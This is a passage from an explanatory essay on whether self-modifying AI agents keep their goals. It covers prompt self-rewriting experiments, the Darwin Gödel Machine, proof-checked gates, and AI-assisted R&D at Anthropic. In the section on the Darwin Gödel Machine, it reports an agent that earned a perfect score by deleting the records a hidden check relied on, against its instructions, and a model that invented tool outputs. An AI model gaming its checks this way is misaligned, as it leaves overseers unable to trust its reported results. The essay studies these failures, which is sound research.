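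The scoring exaggerates small amounts of drift. If a model followed its goal more closely under pressure than without it, Arike and colleagues recorded a zero instead of a negative number, so random variation alone would give an average above zero. Random variation could not plausibly explain scores of 0.51 or more. Some of the apparent drift may also have come from a reasonable reading of the situation. A fund manager who keeps hearing from investors that they want lower emissions might conclude that her instructions are out of date. This would help explain why clearer instructions made such a difference.

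In another version, the model had to pursue profits first as a means of reducing emissions later. It was supposed to return to its original goal once the fund had reached a target. The longer it had spent on profits, the more it failed to switch back. Arike and colleagues see this as a possible early sign of an agent adopting a means as an end. They also found evidence for a simpler explanation, that models become more likely to continue patterns in the text as it gets longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, likewise concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

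Unlike Turner's robot, these trading agents kept the same network throughout. What they had read made some behaviours more likely, which fits shard theory's claim that context determines which goals are active. The theorem on realistic agents also doesn't cover this drift, because the agents lost their goals without choosing to change anything.

### Models asked to change themselves

Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they thought of changes to their values, rather than giving them a change to make. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked and described a future in which its preference would be reversed. For example, a model that preferred a fall in world poverty to receiving a kayak might be asked how much it would like a future in which it preferred the kayak. The larger the difference in utility between the two outcomes, the more severe the reversal.

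Larger models disliked severe reversals more than smaller models did. We would expect this of an agent that judges future changes by its current utility function, as the paperclip machine does. It is also compatible with GPT-4's willingness to remove cycles among its card preferences, since a coherent agent has reason to correct inconsistencies and keep what it cares about most. But both results concern stated preferences about hypothetical changes, and Mazeika and colleagues note that their results do not show models actively resisting such changes.

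It isn't always clear which values a model would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in Japan about as much as ten lives in the United States, yet the same model may deny ranking people by nationality when asked directly. If it reflected on the inconsistency, it could presumably change either its choices or its denial, and we can't tell which from its present answers.

The reports that Anthropic released with several of its Claude models provide some relevant evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, they describe which tasks the models choose and compare tasks by how helpful, harmless, difficult or urgent they are and how much agency they allow. A model's preference for helpful tasks does not show that it wants to keep that preference. Experiments on whether models resist retraining address this more directly, but they usually test whether a model will accept a change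 that someone else makes.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new one, hold test conversations with a copy that used the draft, and then either adopt the draft or declare that it had finished. If it adopted the draft, the new version had the same options. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier in some runs and better in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Each of the six models did three runs under each of these three conditions, for a total of 54.

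Stroganov also checked some of the changes adopted in the runs where models tried to improve themselves. The model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. A copy with the old prompt then judged the answers without knowing which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | New answer better | Old answer better | No reliable difference |
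|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A model that chose to stop changing its prompt when it could have continued was stable in roughly Yudkowsky's sense, at least with respect to the prompt. Both Claude models always stopped, usually within a few rounds, but GPT-4o hardly ever did. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model was still rewriting its prompt at the end. The prompt's length hardly changed, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new.

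GPT-4o's wording was unstable, but the values it stated were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even after a hundred rounds. Stroganov also searched for words related to domination, deception and seeking power in the 134 prompts that models wrote without an assigned goal, and found none.

Comparing old and new answers tests whether an agent has the foresight it needs to protect its goals. Stroganov asked a copy with the old prompt to judge, which is the standard that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would use. GPT-5.1 often failed by this standard, adopting prompts that its earlier version judged to be worse. GPT-4o described one rewrite as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles. None of the 20 changes that Stroganov checked reliably changed GPT-4o's answers. None of the models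 took into account that a test conversation might have gone well by chance. An agent that approves changes on evidence this poor could eventually approve one that damages its values, even if it intends to keep them.

The samples are small, and most of the Claude models' successes came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no reliable difference. The high rate of rejected drafts may therefore reflect when these models stop more than how well they choose.

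The instruction also affected what the models preserved. When GPT-4o tried to become happier, references to being an AI had disappeared from its prompt by the tenth round. One Grok-4 run with the same instruction renamed itself Lumen at the first change, but all three runs that aimed at improvement kept the name Grok. A shard theorist could say that the two instructions activated different values. The models may also simply have been doing as they were told, since a request for a happier self leaves more room for invention than a request for a better assistant.

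Stroganov warns that these results concern the text of the prompts, which may not match how the models behave. A model can write that it values honesty and still avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, as models did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The underlying network also stayed the same throughout. If training has disposed a network to write about honesty, it will probably do so in every round, whether or not the previous prompt mentioned honesty.

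An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting a run with a prompt containing an unusual value, such as a strong preference for granite over marble. If the model kept that value through many rewrites despite being free to delete it, and did not add it when starting from an empty prompt, the prompt would be helping to preserve its own contents. Even then, the same network would evaluate every successor. In the tiling proofs, each successor also takes over the evaluation, so an error in one generation's standards can affect every later decision.

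## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In Stroganov's experiment, language models could rewrite only their own instructions. The Gödel machine could change any part of its code once it had proved the change worthwhile. Schmidhuber points out that the proof must account for any changes the rewritten machine might later make to itself, so the machine should reject a rewrite that would lead to damaging ones.

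The proof protects only the machine's utility. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment that rewards repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Some proofs of benefit should be easy to find. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the exact gain. Most useful changes to a modern coding agent are harder to prove. Such an agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions, tools and a way of working. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that the benefit of adding a tool, such as one for running tests, depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how the model will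 respond to the tool in all the software it might encounter, and nobody has such axioms.

### Testing a change instead of proving it

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with programming tests. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with one coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is frozen, meaning that nothing in the process retrains it, but the agent can edit the Python program around it. At first this program offers only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats four steps:

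1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Those with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

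After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the initial agents. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | Language model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
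| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

For the second and third rows, Zhang and colleagues ran the program that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different model. It still helped, so the gains did not depend on one model. The changes included a more precise editing tool and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a language model choose the best attempt. These results date from May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can handle current coding tests with simpler programs around them.

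The ability to edit code is the only property here that comes close to tiling. Every agent in the archive has it, because the system discards any that don't. The system, not the parent, decides which offspring survive, so no agent has to trust another and the Löbian obstacle never arises. The system preserves test scores less strictly. High scores improve an agent's chance of becoming a parent, but twice during the SWE-bench run the line that led to the best agent passed through an agent that scored below its parent.

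Every agent calls the same frozen language model, so the model's values are the same after 80 rounds as at the start. They stay the same because nobody retrains the model, not because any agent chose to keep them. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training scripts and so update the model. That could change the model's values, and the coding tests would not reveal the change because they do not examine values.

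### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool that it had never run. An automatic check, hidden from the agents, scored each one from 0 to 2. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the records that the check relied on, without solving the problem. Its instructions prohibited changing those records. Agents exploited the scoring this way more often when they could see how the check worked.

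Selection by score favours such a change whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no evidence of malicious behaviour.

Better tests can reduce the problem, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic test can remove it entirely. They call a program that accepts or rejects updates a gate. A perfect gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the right output is 1 and the current program outputs 0. A new program could run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a program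 that is no better than the current one or rejects an improvement. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't solve the problem.

A gate can still avoid every bad update if it is strict enough, for example by rejecting everything. It can also be exactly right about a limited measure, such as a finite set of tests with a time limit. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. Their examples are contrived, and the theorems don't establish how often real agents will produce anything similar. The case of the agent that removed its records suggests that programs not contrived for the purpose can also exploit their gates.

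A test can also accept a useless change by chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit this risk in *Statistical Gödel Machines* by giving the whole series of rewrites a fixed error budget. With an illustrative budget of 5%, the first change might have at most a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The chance that even one useless change gets through is at most 5%, however many changes follow.

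This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument for proofs, which was that small independent risks add up over many rewrites. If the risks shrink fast enough, their total stays small. But each test must then be stricter than the last, so the system must either gather more evidence or reject more good changes. The guarantee also covers only the score the designers specified, so an agent that reliably raises that score by deleting records would pass.

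### Letting agents edit more of the process

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next change, and the agents can't edit it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite this procedure too. The agents' scores rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The first increase overstates how much the agents improved at prediction, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format.

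Some agents added a memory and a way to track their own performance. Their improved procedures also helped produce better agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. But the language model and the tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing parent agents. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that improvement can speed itself up or continue without limit.

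*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator can take over only after a check against ground truth that does not depend on any evaluator.

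Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents will have to evaluate and adapt their own learning to keep improving, because a learning process designed by people may stop suiting them as their tasks and abilities change. They also want human oversight to develop alongside these abilities. Their proposal would make the tiling problem more pressing, because an agent's own standards would then affect which successors survive.

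### Changes that come with proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) returns to proofs, but the claims to be proved are narrower than those a Gödel machine has to prove. A person or a language model proposes a change to a program, with a proof that the change meets a stated requirement. A small, trusted program checks the proof, much like the verifier in Fallenstein and Soares's design, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

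Amin demonstrates the idea on an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose own rules can be changed. Each change must be a conservative extension, meaning it can add new behaviour but must preserve what the interpreter already did. One change lets a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3, and the gate accepts the change with its proof. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 plus 2 would then give 6, so no valid proof could exist.

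The interpreter has several levels, and a program can change even a gate's requirement if the change passes the gate one level up. This resembles the chain of stronger and weaker theories that avoids the Löbian obstacle. Amin leaves open how proofs behave when such reflection repeats, and which systems and gates can't work together at all.

Proofs like these could cover much of what the Darwin Gödel Machine edits. For example, a programmer could state and prove that one of its new editing tools replaces a piece of text only if that text appears exactly once in a file. The gate would also have blocked the agent that removed its records, but only if the designers had thought to require a proof that every use of a tool leaves a record in the original form.

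A proof about the editing tool would not show that the tool makes the agent better at its work, because that depends on how the language model uses it. The proof also would not show what the model values. A proof checker needs a precise statement, and nobody has worked out how to express "this network values honesty" as a property of the network's numbers. Engineers may be able to prove that the surrounding program never sends an email without a person's approval, whatever the model produces. That would limit the harm bad values could do, but it would not show that the model's values were good or that the next model would share them.

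### How much AI systems contribute to their successors

AI companies do change the model itself, and they now use existing models to help develop new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

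METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It published its findings on 5 November, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises them. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

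Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

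These figures measure speed and output, so they don't show whether a new model keeps the values of the model that helped build it. These accounts also don't describe any model that has to approve its successor, as an agent does in tiling theory, because people at the company make that judgement.

Anthropic also decides whether it has reached the thresholds in its own safety policy. One threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements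 can be true, because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

Outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR can publish its disagreement, subject to Anthropic's right to redact confidential information, but Anthropic still makes the decision about the threshold.
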